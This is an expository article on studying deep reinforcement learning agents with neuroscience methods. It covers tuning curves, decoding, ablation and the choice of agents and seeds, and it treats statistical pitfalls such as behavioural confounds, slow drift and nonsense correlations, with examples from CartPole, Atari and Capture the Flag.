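# Using neuroscience methods to study what deep reinforcement learning agents represent

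## Deep reinforcement learning agents as objects of neuroscience

To learn what a brain encodes, neuroscientists record from single cells while an animal does something, look for patterns across many cells at once, and damage or silence tissue to see which abilities are affected. Researchers have applied the same methods to deep reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to play video games, steer simulated bodies or search an arena for food. Training adjusts a large number of connection strengths until the agent's behaviour earns reward. Because nobody writes the rules the agent follows, researchers have to run experiments after training to find out what those connections compute.

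*Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines a deep reinforcement learning system as one that maximises long-term reward using representations learned by a deep neural network. Older systems often relied on features specified by a designer, which could be read directly. Learned representations have to be investigated, and this gives neuroscientists something to study.

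### Observation, action, reward

The running example is a small task described in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation, in which a pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track. At each time step the agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The simulated environment computes the result and returns a new observation and a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts past 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

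In reinforcement learning, the agent isn't given the correct push to learn from, whereas each training example in supervised learning includes the right answer. The agent has to try pushes and find out which ones lead to long episodes. Its pushes also determine what it observes next, so two agents trained on the same task can have quite different experience.

What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

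$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return is about 99 if the pole will stay up for 500 steps and about 9.6 if it will fall after ten more. Value is the agent's estimate of the return from its present situation.

Some agents estimate a value for each action and take the action with the highest estimate. A pole-balancing agent of this type has two outputs, the value of pushing left and the value of pushing right. Other agents output a probability for each action (the policy) and a single estimate of value. The policy and value outputs often share most of the network. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied a foraging agent in which one layer of 512 units feeds both. Sharing matters to investigators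 because a unit in a shared layer may track value closely without contributing to the choice of action.

A unit is one element of a layer. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of a connection, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation, which Botvinick and colleagues compare to a neuron's spike rate. In a feedforward network, activations depend only on the current observation. This is enough for balancing the pole because the observation includes both velocities. Without them, an upright pole that is standing still looks the same as one swinging through the vertical, and the network needs earlier observations to distinguish them. One solution is to feed in several recent observations together. The other is to use a recurrent network, in which activations at one step also feed into the next. These carried-over activations are called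 the recurrent state and are usually compared to working memory in the brain.

The foraging agent sees only a 9-by-11-square window of a 96-by-96-square arena, and has to return to food and water that it passed long before. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced the agent's recurrent layer with a feedforward one, its performance fell significantly.

### Recording, decoding and ablating

Suppose a trained pole-balancing agent has one hidden layer of 64 units and no longer learns. The investigator runs it for a thousand episodes and saves the 64 activations at every step, which take the place of electrode recordings, along with the four numbers the agent observes and the push it chooses.

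A unit's tuning curve for angle plots its average activation over all steps at which the pole leaned between two and three degrees, then between three and four, and so on. Physiologists draw the same kind of curve for a visual neuron by plotting its firing rate against the orientation of a bar of light. The more clearly a unit's activation differs between angles, the more selective the unit is for angle. Many units will respond to a combination of angle and cart velocity, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity.

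Decoding works in the opposite direction, predicting the variable from the activations of many units. The investigator fits a simple model, usually linear, on part of the data to predict the pole's angle from all 64 activations, then tests its predictions on the rest. Neuroscientists do the same with populations of recorded cells. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a penalised linear regression to predict the foraging agent's position a given number of steps in the past or future from its 512 recurrent activations. They trained the regression on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the last quarter.

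Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion, or of silencing cells with light. The investigator fixes a unit's activation, for example at zero, then runs the agent again and measures how long the pole stays up. Ablation is one type of intervention, a class that includes any deliberate change to the activations to see whether behaviour changes.

### What the investigator of an agent has

Neuroscience methods are far easier to apply to a network than to an animal. As Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) explain in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, the investigator can measure every unit's response to any stimulus, knows every connection strength, and can perturb units precisely. The investigator also has the whole training history, including every stimulus the network has received and the rule that set its weights. Silencing a single chosen neuron in an animal is technically hard,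 whereas silencing a unit in an agent takes one line of code and can be undone by deleting that line.

Recordings from an agent have no measurement noise either, and the investigator can repeat an experiment without limit. The investigator can restart the pole from the same four starting values, with the same random draws, and change one unit, whereas an animal begins its second trial having learned something from the first. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, says that experimenters have far more access to artificial networks than even to *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons.

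Lindsay notes that researchers can attribute a puzzling result in a brain to an unrecorded region or a shift in the animal's state. These explanations aren't available for a network, yet people still struggle to explain how trained networks work, so she concludes that recording technology cannot have been the only obstacle to understanding brains. She proposes using networks to test neuroscience methods by applying a method, stating the hypothesis it suggests, and then running the experiment that would refute it. She prefers networks to the simulated microprocessor that Jonas and Kording used because networks share basic features with neural tissue.

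*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists generating suitable data as one of the special difficulties of analysing recurrent agents. An image classifier can be given any pictures in any order, but a recurrent agent's response to an observation depends on what came before, and which histories occur depends on the agent's own behaviour. Researchers can feed the agent arbitrary sequences, but it may never encounter those sequences when it acts for itself.

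### Present, used, shared with a brain

Researchers can ask whether a variable is present in an agent's activations, whether the agent uses it, and whether a brain does the same. These questions need different evidence, and much confusion comes from answering one with evidence for another.

The presence of information is the easiest to establish. The pole agent receives the cart's position as one of its four inputs. A linear decoder can usually recover that position from the 64 hidden units even in an untrained agent with random connection strengths, because random mixtures of the inputs still carry the information in them. Accurate decoding of the cart's position therefore does not show that the agent learned to represent it.

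Being able to decode the cart's position from the activations also does not show that the agent uses it. An agent could hold the pole up for a long time while ignoring the cart's position, until the cart ran off the end of the track, and the position would be just as decodable throughout. To test whether the agent uses the position, the investigator has to change the activations so that they indicate a different one and see whether the pushes change. Results from image classifiers suggest that intuition is a poor substitute for this experiment. Barrett and colleagues report ablations in which a unit's selectivity for one class of image had little relation to the damage done by removing it, although neuroscientists had long taken sharp tuning as a sign of importance. A later analysis, which measured the effect on the worst-affected class instead of overall accuracy, found a weak relation (a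 correlation with a magnitude of about 0.2).

Comparing agents with brains requires the same measurement on both. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) tests whether internal activity before a turn predicts the turn's direction in fruit flies (*Drosophila*) and in agents. The agent data match the fly data in quantity, with nine 30-minute runs for nine flies, and the researchers tuned the decoder once, on the fly data, and used it unchanged on the agents. They also measured how well past behaviour alone predicts the turn, because without that control, a high score from neural activity might only mean that turns are predictable from past behaviour. Nine of the 20 training methods produced agents that never turned or turned only one way, which left no direction to predict. A match between an agent and the flies would have shown that both carry advance information about turns to a similar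 degree, but not whether they compute it in a similar way or act on it.

### From the cat's visual cortex to Atari

The practice of characterising cells one at a time owes most to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in 1959 reported recordings from single neurons in the cat's visual cortex. They found cells that respond to an edge in one small part of the visual field. The region and pattern that a cell responds to make up its receptive field. Later researchers continued to describe individual cells by their receptive fields, partly because they could record only a few cells at a time.

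The comparison with trained networks goes back to the 1980s. David Zipser and Richard Andersen published theirs in *Nature* in 1988, and a companion paper, Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, lays out the evidence at length. People with damage to this part of the brain can see an object and yet fail to reach accurately for it. The area therefore seemed a likely place for the brain to convert an object's position on the retina into its position relative to the head, which requires knowing where the eyes point. Andersen's group had monkeys look at nine different points while a light flashed at the same place on the retina. Of 87 neurons, all but 16 changed their response to the flash with the direction of gaze. A product described the firing rate well:

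$$A = G(e_x, e_y) \times W(r_x, r_y)$$

where $W$ is the response to a position on the retina and $G$ a gain set by the position of the eyes. They never found a cell that signalled position relative to the head whatever the eyes were doing. That information had to lie in the population.

They then trained a small network to do the conversion. It had a 10-by-10 grid of retinal inputs, four inputs for eye position, one hidden layer, and outputs for position relative to the head. They used backpropagation, which calculates from the output error how to adjust each connection. After about 1,000 trials, the error was smaller than the 8-degree spacing of the retinal inputs, and the hidden units resembled the neurons. Their receptive fields were fixed to the retina, and their gain rose or fell steadily with eye position. The match was incomplete. About 22% of the recorded cells had a gain that peaked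 at some middle eye position, and no hidden unit had such a gain. The most complicated receptive fields in the cortex resembled those of the network before training. In his own account of the work, Zipser says the hidden units explained about half of the neurons.

Some of the resemblance was probably due to how the network was set up. Andersen and Zipser modelled the inputs on cells already recorded in the same area, and a unit that adds a steadily rising eye-position signal to a retinal signal, then passes the sum through an S-shaped curve, will tend to show this kind of gain for that reason alone. They also suggested that the cortex carries out the algorithm that backpropagation had discovered, but the result is little evidence of how the cortex acquires that algorithm. In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan soon trained a network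 on the same problem by reinforcement learning, and it behaved like both the backpropagation network and the neurons.

Larger agents were hard to train because reinforcement learning with neural networks tended to be unstable. A backgammon program of the early 1990s remained a rare success until 2013, when the deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari games from screen images. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) recorded the 512 activations of DQN's last hidden layer for each of 120,000 game states. They then mapped the states by their activations using t-SNE, an algorithm that tends to place similar points close together. They coloured the map by value, by time and by hand-made features such as the position of the ball, and examined the clusters by eye.

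In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, one group of clusters contained the states in which the agent was cutting a tunnel through the left side of the wall. The agent stayed in that group until it finished the tunnel, and value rose as the bricks were destroyed. A bug in the emulator sometimes let the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and those states formed a separate cluster with the high value of a finished tunnel. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the map separated states with and without a rescued diver, but having a diver did not raise the value. The game rewards the player for divers only on surfacing with six, and the agent never collected more than two. It scored around 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. These scores describe the DQN of that time, not what agents can do now.

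Zahavy and colleagues compared their work to functional brain imaging, and it shares that method's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Their map shows what information is present in the network's activity, but not whether the network uses it. They also credited DQN's success to the hierarchy of clusters in the map, which the map cannot establish. Successive frames of a game look alike, so some of the clustering may come from the pixels, and the same map for an untrained network would help show how much. Their saliency maps, which mark the pixels to which the value output is most sensitive, came closer to showing what the network uses. These picked out the digits of the score. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent without those pixels, which would have been a better test of whether the agent relies on the score.

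In 2020, Botvinick and colleagues reviewed what deep reinforcement learning could offer neuroscience. Most earlier comparisons between artificial networks and brains had used supervised networks, which do not act or receive reward. Reinforcement learning had given neuroscience its leading account of dopamine, as a signal of the difference between received and expected reward, but had offered little on how animals represent their situation. Deep reinforcement learning combines the two approaches, so reward shapes the network's representations. DQN, for example, tends to group screens that have similar implications for play, whereas an image classifier groups pictures that share a label. Botvinick and colleagues found only a few direct comparisons with neural data. In one, Song and colleagues trained a recurrent agent on a choice task and found units resembling neurons in the orbitofrontal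 cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. In another, Dabney and colleagues tested an idea from engineering, that an agent should learn the whole distribution of possible rewards instead of the average, and found signs of it in the dopamine cells of mice.

Botvinick and colleagues add that nobody knows whether or how a brain implements backpropagation, and that engineers build most agents without considering biology. Both points weaken any claim that a brain works as an agent does, but they do not affect the study of agents for their own sake, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues emphasised in 2025. They study a foraging agent as if it were an animal, first observing its behaviour and then decoding its activity, because reward curves did not show what they wanted to know. Agents with a full view and agents that saw only what was in front of them reached similar final scores but foraged in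 markedly different ways.

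## Choosing the agents, layers and episodes to record

Agents with similar scores can behave very differently, so findings from a recording of one may not hold for another. Before analysing anything, the investigator has to decide how many agents to train and with which algorithm, which activations to save, and what the agents will be doing during the recording. Mistakes in these choices are hard to fix later because analysis can't recover a distinction that the recording doesn't contain.

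### Layers and recurrent cells

Many agents compute the policy and the value estimate in separate networks, called the actor and the critic. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compares this arrangement with a single shared network. The agents learned to play Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts the action probabilities directly. The researchers estimated mutual information, which is how much knowing a network's features reduces uncertainty about a variable.

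Compared with the shared network, the separate actor carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the separate critic carried 35% more. Information about the action taken between two successive steps rose by 23% in the actor and fell by 48% in the critic. Information about value rose by 37% in the actor and 41% in the critic. Someone who recorded only the critic could conclude that the agent discards information about its actions that the actor has kept.

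Agents of different designs can also be hard to compare because they may have no layer in common. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) decodes an agent's position in a maze from the last recurrent layer if the agent has one, and from the last convolutional layer if it is purely feedforward. This is sensible, but differences in decoding accuracy may then reflect the type of layer as well as whether the agent has memory.

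A recurrent layer offers several things to record. The usual kind is the long short-term memory (LSTM) cell, which updates itself at each step as follows:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the cell state, $h_t$ the output, $g_t$ the candidate new content, and $\odot$ element-wise multiplication. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and control how much the cell keeps, writes and outputs. Later layers receive only $h_t$. If an output gate is near zero, information can stay in the cell state for many steps without appearing in the output. The cell state is therefore the one to record when studying what the agent remembers, and the output when studying what it can act on now. The gates show when the cell writes or erases. The memory system in *Been There, Done That* (2018) stores cell states, which hold what the agent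 has learned about a task, and restores them when a similar cue appears.

Larger agents offer more options for what to record. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent has three recurrent layers, each of which updates three times per move. Each update has a cell state, an output and four gates, so there are 54 arrays to choose from for every move. Only the last layer's output at the last update feeds into the choice of action. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead examines a Sokoban agent's cell states at every layer, which suits a search for plans that the agent may be holding for later.

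The design of the recurrent cell also matters. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* compares cells that add the previous action to their input with cells that multiply by it. In maps of 1,000 hidden states, the additive cell's states grouped mainly by action, while the multiplicative cell's states grouped mainly by the situation in the environment. In the additive network with the median score, the separation by situation disappeared, so the map also depended on which seed the researchers plotted.

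### Behaviour as a confound

In most animal experiments, the experimenter chooses the stimuli. When an agent acts freely, its policy determines which situations it encounters, so variables that are separate in the environment become correlated in the recording.

Suppose a foraging agent is near food on 200 of 1,000 recorded steps, and turns left on 180 of those steps and 80 of the other 800. A unit that is active exactly when the agent turns left will be active on 90% of the steps near food and 10% of the rest, so it will look like a food detector. Only the 20 steps near food without a left turn and the 80 left turns away from food can show that the unit tracks turning left instead. If the agent turned left whenever it was near food and at no other time, there would be no such steps, and a longer recording wouldn't help.

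Elapsed time is an easily overlooked confound. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid within 32 steps, for a reward that shrank with every step. The agents saw only the squares in front of them. An LSTM agent succeeded on 84% of test maps and a small feedforward agent on 59%. A second experiment, with longer training and new maps, showed that the LSTM's recurrent state served mostly as a clock rather than as a memory of the room. The LSTM reached 95.0%, while a feedforward agent of the same size reached 91.7% with the step number as an input and 65.1% without it. An investigator who had chosen the LSTM agent to study spatial memory would have needed these comparison agents to discover that it was mostly tracking time.

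Forcing the agent's actions breaks some of the correlations. The investigator can override the policy so that the agent turns right near food on half of its visits, or move the agent along a scripted path. This separates food from the turn the agent makes, but not from the turn the policy favours. The network may still assign a high probability to "left" while the simulator carries out "right", and a unit that drives left turns will stay active. Separating food from the favoured turn requires states in which food is equally close but the policy favours left in some and right in others. Placing food on different sides of the agent may be enough to produce such states.

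Replay lets an investigator compare agents on the same observations. The investigator saves one agent's observations and feeds them to another in the same order, so differences in activation cannot come from differences in observations. A recurrent agent needs the whole sequence from the start, along with past actions and rewards if it receives those as inputs. However, the replayed observations follow from the first agent's actions, which the second agent might not have chosen.

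Some recurrent agents also carry their state from one episode to the next. The agents in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) learn a new task over a trial of several episodes and keep their cell state and output throughout. A script for such an agent has to cover the whole trial, and two episodes from the same trial are not independent recordings.

### Does the training method shape the representation?

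Three studies compared agents or networks that differed in how they were trained, with increasingly tight control over what the networks saw during recording.

*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collects agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 Atari games, with at least three seeds each. A2C and IMPALA adjust the policy directly; DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X learn the values of actions; and an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm evolve the weights by random variation and selection. All the agents have the same basic convolutional design. The researchers recorded each agent for 2,500 steps of play, saving the screens, the hidden activations and the game's 1,024 bits of memory.

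One study found that a unit in the third convolutional layer of an Ape-X agent playing Seaquest followed the player's submarine. It found no such unit in the evolved agents, whose activity seemed more spread out. The agents also played differently. The evolved agents and the A2C agents dived to the bottom and shot fish until their oxygen ran out, whereas the Ape-X agents visited a different set of game states. The evolved agents' training method, poorer play or narrower range of screens could explain why the study found no submarine unit in them.

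Such and colleagues tested how well behaviour reveals an agent's algorithm by training a classifier to identify the algorithm from a single screen. Across 13 games, the average F1 score ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect classification. The test set was a fifth of the frames, apparently from the same agents as the training frames, so the classifier may have learned the habits of individual agents as well as those of algorithms. To reduce the confound, researchers can use the collection's agents that were saved when they reached human-level scores, and can match states across agents using the game's memory, which describes states in the same way for every agent.

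One of their findings concerns connection strengths, so it does not depend on the recorded episodes. Each network received the current frame and the three before it. In networks trained with four gradient-based algorithms, the first layer weighted the current frame most heavily, whereas the evolved networks showed no preference.

*Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) removed differences in what the networks saw by showing every network, including untrained ones, the same 2,048 test images and recording four layers. One was the visual network of an agent that controls a simulated rodent in four tasks, such as jumping gaps and searching a maze. The researchers also trained the same architecture with seven other objectives on images from the agent's own exploration. Four objectives were supervised, such as naming the task from the image,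 and three were unsupervised, such as reconstructing the image.

The reinforcement learning network was the least similar to the others on average, especially in the first three layers. In the later layers, its units responded to fewer images. In the last layer, it took 22 principal components (independent directions of variation) to account for 85% of the variance, compared with 1.3 to 10.7 for the other trained objectives. The untrained networks also had high dimensionality in that layer, which suggests that the other objectives reduced dimensionality more than reinforcement learning raised it.

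Lindsay and colleagues also tried to predict the rodent's next movement from vision alone and did very poorly, although the agent needs vision for its tasks. They suspect that visual information affects behaviour over longer periods, through the recurrent layers downstream. If so, recording only the visual network would miss this effect. The larger weakness is that they had only one reinforcement learning network, compared with three networks for each of the other objectives.

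Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, compared two reinforcement learning algorithms by training one network with DQN and another with PPO to reach a goal in a maze previously used with mice. The networks had identical layers up to the outputs. The researchers recorded both networks in every state of the maze, so the sample of states did not depend on either network's policy.

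They asked which pairs of states each network represented alike. Some pairs are symmetric, meaning that they become interchangeable once the actions are relabelled. Formally, a symmetry $g$ preserves both the transition probabilities and the rewards:

$$P(s,a,s') = P(g s,\, g a,\, g s'), \qquad r(s,a) = r(g s,\, g a)$$

In a two-by-two grid with the goal at the top right, the top-left and bottom-right squares are symmetric, but the best action is to move right from the top left and up from the bottom right. Other pairs of squares share a best action without being symmetric. The DQN network represented symmetric states similarly, while the PPO network represented states with the same best action similarly.

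Halvagal and colleagues measured how much the two groupings overlapped, because a large overlap would have made this contrast mean little. Of all pairs of states, 2.4% were symmetric and 30% shared a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best action, but only 5% of the same-action pairs were symmetric. So PPO's grouping by action cannot be a by-product of symmetry, but some of DQN's weaker grouping by action probably is.

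DQN and PPO differ in their training data as well as their objective, since DQN learns from a store of past experience and PPO only from fresh experience. To separate the effects of these differences, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with deep SARSA, which estimates action values like DQN but learns from fresh experience like PPO. On a smaller maze, its representation resembled DQN's, which suggests that the objective explains why DQN and PPO learn different representations.

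What DQN had learned is less certain, because symmetric states in this maze also have the same value, and a network that simply encoded value would give the same result. The two algorithms also differed less clearly in other tasks. In the pole-balancing task, both represented same-action states similarly, and only DQN represented mirror-image states similarly. In Pong, PPO grouped states by action only in the later layers, so recording only the early layers would have missed this grouping.

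### The seed as the independent sample

The main maze comparison had one network per algorithm, so another seed might have changed the results. Lindsay and colleagues saw little variation among networks trained the same way. But Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) found in *Individual differences among deep neural network models* that image classifiers differing only in their random starting weights developed substantially different middle and later layers, despite similar accuracy. The results may be compatible, because Lindsay and colleagues compared this variation with the much larger differences between networks trained on different objectives.

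Agents are likely to vary more between seeds than classifiers do, because a different seed can change an agent's behaviour and therefore its training data. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reward varies widely between runs of the same setup and warns that a standard deviation can understate this variation. The main experiment in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 400 PPO agents, with 100 seeds for each of four conditions. Some agents had to pass all their information through a two-dimensional bottleneck. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that, in these experiments, bottlenecked agents that started out favouring different actions also came to mix their features differently. Whether two seeds agree can therefore depend on which policies they reached.

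In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained three Pong agents by the same recipe on top of fixed random visual features. They ended with 5, 7 and 11 active units out of 64. The agent with 5 active units scored 14.1, and the other two scored 18.4 and 18.7. Recording a million more frames from the first agent would make its count of 5 more certain, but would not show that the same recipe can also produce an agent with 11.

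Reveron-Fonseca's analysis of 30 seeds per architecture expresses the point in general form. The variance of an average score, on a fixed set of maps, is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}$$

for $n_s$ seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ runs of each agent on each map. More maps and more runs shrink the second and third terms, but only more seeds shrink the first. In this task, detecting a 20-point difference in success between the two architectures took 3 seeds, a 10-point difference 11, and a 5-point difference 43. Testing each agent three times instead of once only reduced the 43 to 36.

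Yes-or-no summaries did much worse. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the same saved networks with new random draws, the verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM agents. Detecting a 10-point difference in that verdict would take 93 seeds. These figures come from one small task, but a verdict such as "this agent has a food unit" also depends on a threshold, so it could have the same problem.

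A claim about a training method needs agents trained from several random seeds, because each agent counts as one sample, however many units or time steps are recorded from it. The 512 units of a layer share a training history and feed into the same outputs, and successive steps have nearly the same observation. Even for a claim about a single agent, treating 100,000 steps as 100,000 samples inflates the sample size and can produce a tiny p-value. Separate episodes are better samples for that kind of claim.

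With paired seeds, an exact test can flip the signs of the seeds' differences in every combination and count how often the average is at least as extreme as the observed one. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^n$, so with five pairs it cannot go below 0.06, however large the effect. Five agents also give an imprecise estimate of how common a feature is. If all five have it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such agents that have the feature runs from 48% to 100%. With 20 out of 20, the interval starts at 83%.

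A single trained network can still show that something is possible. The Ape-X agent, for example, shows that learning action values from pixels can produce a unit that follows the submarine. Showing that Ape-X usually produces such a unit would require training more agents with different random seeds. Attributing the unit to the learning of action values would also require comparing these agents with others that behave similarly but were trained with different algorithms. A single network can also refute the claim that a feature always appears, provided the investigator has looked in the right layer and in situations where the feature would show.

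## Measuring what single units respond to

The simplest analysis of a recording checks whether one unit's activation changes with one variable. It needs only a few lines of code, but it can easily show tuning that isn't there. It can also miss units that strongly affect behaviour.

### Tuning curves and selectivity scores

If the investigator sorts the time steps into one-degree bins from −12 to 12 degrees, a unit's tuning curve for the pole's angle consists of 24 averages. A competent agent keeps the pole close to upright, so the outer bins may hold only a few steps from one or two failing episodes. The investigator therefore has reason to doubt a sharp peak in those bins until checking how many separate episodes contributed to it.

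Comparing many units requires a single score per curve. The correlation between activation and variable is the usual choice, but it measures only how well a straight line fits. A unit that responds to how far the pole leans, in either direction, has a V-shaped curve and a correlation near zero. For a variable with categories, such as the chosen action, the Fisher discriminant ratio compares the distance between the category averages with the spread inside each category. With two actions it is

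$$F = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation before each action. If a unit averages 0.8 before left pushes and 0.5 before right pushes, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both cases, the ratio is 0.5. For three or more actions, the usual version divides the variance between the category averages by the variance within categories.

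A regression on several variables helps when those variables are correlated with each other. The investigator predicts the unit's activation from all of them, then refits the regression without one and measures how much the explained variance ($R^2$) falls. If $R^2$ is 0.60 with all four of the pole agent's inputs and 0.55 without cart velocity, then cart velocity adds only 0.05 to what the other three inputs explain, even if the unit correlates strongly with it.

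A regression can detect only the combinations of variables that the investigator includes. For example, a unit might be active whenever the pole is falling, which means that angle and angular velocity have the same sign. If all four combinations of sign are equally common, the unit is active half the time whichever way the pole leans and whichever way it moves. Its activity is then uncorrelated with either variable, and a regression on both explains none of its variance. A regression that also includes the product of the two signs explains all of it. This is an extreme case of mixed selectivity, and one-variable tuning curves cannot detect it.

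### Slow signals and false tuning

To interpret a score, the investigator needs to know how large it would be for a unit unrelated to the variable. With 1,000 independent samples, two unrelated signals have a correlation beyond ±0.06 only 5% of the time. But successive steps of an episode are not independent, because the pole's angle and many activations change slowly.

Take two unrelated signals, each with a step-to-step correlation $\rho$ of 0.99. If each signal's correlation with its own past shrinks by the same factor at every step, the effective number of samples is roughly

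$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho_x\rho_y}{1+\rho_x\rho_y} = 1000 \times \frac{1-0.98}{1+0.98} \approx 10$$

With ten effective samples, the correlation threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 0.6 instead of 0.06. Around 84% of unrelated pairs would pass the naive test, so in a layer of 64 units, about 54 would look tuned to a variable that none of them follows. Saving the activations less often doesn't help. Saving them every tenth step gives 100 samples with a correlation of 0.90 between consecutive samples, and the formula still gives 10 effective samples.

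Value is especially prone to this problem. The return at one step is the current reward plus $\gamma$ times the return at the next, so even if rewards arrived completely at random, returns at consecutive steps would have a correlation of $\gamma$, which is often 0.99. Neuroscientists had the same problem with neurons thought to encode the value of particular actions. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that even weak correlations over time in neural data can make neurons appear to encode action value when they don't. They argued that the published evidence for such neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, was subject either to this confound or to another that could not be removed by reanalyzing the same experiments. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* also notes that neural activity and action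 value both tend to drift slowly.

The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical demonstration by Meijer, who correlated the activity of mouse neurons with cryptocurrency prices. About 70% of the neurons appeared to follow the prices.

Shuffling the time steps, which many people try first, makes things worse because it looks like a proper control. It destroys the slow drift in one signal, so it produces the null distribution for 1,000 independent samples, with the threshold back at 0.06. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) applied this shuffle to pairs of unrelated random walks to measure how badly it fails. The same shuffle was valid for the individual steps of the walks, which are independent. An investigator can similarly correlate changes in activation with changes in the variable, but this misses any relation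 that shows only over long periods.

A circular shift preserves the drift. The investigator shifts the activation series by a random number of steps, moves the values that run past the end to the beginning, and recomputes the correlation with the unshifted variable. After 1,000 random shifts, the p-value is the share of all 1,001 correlations, including the original, that are at least as strong as the original. *Correlated Components Analysis* (2018) describes a version for data from several subjects, which shifts all of one subject's signals by the same amount to preserve the relations among them.

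However, a small shift hardly changes a slow signal. With a step-to-step correlation of 0.99, a signal still correlates 0.37 with itself after 100 steps, and takes about 300 steps to fall to 0.05. In a recording of 1,000 steps, only about 400 shifts are at least 300 steps from zero in both directions, and most of those nearly duplicate one another. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) reports the same difficulty with brain responses to natural stimuli and describes circular shifting as infeasible for recordings shorter than a few minutes. For an agent, recording more steps solves the problem.

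The cross-episode null pairs the unit's activations in one episode with the variable from another. Both signals keep their drift and anything that happens at the same point in every episode. Suppose a unit's activation and the agent's distance from home both climb from the start of each episode. A circular shift breaks that alignment, so the test would classify the unit as a distance unit even if it only tracked elapsed time. Under the cross-episode null, the unit would not be classified that way, because mismatched episodes show the same correlation as matched ones. With four episodes there are 24 ways to pair them, so the p-value cannot go below about 0.04. Investigators can record thousands of episodes from an agent, but they have to cut them to a common length.

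Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared several remedies on simulated drifting signals. Two worked best. One exchanges data between recordings made under the same conditions. The other, the "pseudosession" method, is for variables that the experimenter generates at random, and it builds the null distribution from fresh draws from the same generator. These draws can be invalid when the variable depends on the agent's actions. For example, food may come into view only because the agent turned towards it, and a fresh draw that ignores the turn describes a situation that couldn't have occurred. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, deal with this by redrawing the variable conditional on the subject's earlier actions. A simulator makes this practical because its code specifies exactly which events are random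 and with what probabilities.

Even a correct test produces false positives when run many times. Testing 64 units against four variables takes 256 tests, of which about 13 will pass a 5% threshold by chance.

### A unit for the teammate's flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known single units in a game-playing agent. The agents played Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to carry each other's flag home, in a modified version of the shooter Quake III. The researchers trained 30 agents together on randomly generated maps, and the agents came to win more often than strong human players. To find out what the agents had learned about the game, the researchers extracted 200 yes-or-no features from the game engine, such as whether the agent had the flag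 or had recently seen its teammate.

Jaderberg and colleagues found a unit that was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. They compared it to concept cells, neurons in the human brain that respond to one person or thing across very different pictures. After 45,000 training games, the agent's recurrent state already carried this information, but it was spread over many units. A single unit separated the two cases sharply only at around 200,000 games. Someone who examined units one at a time early in training could have wrongly concluded that the agent didn't represent whether its teammate had the flag.

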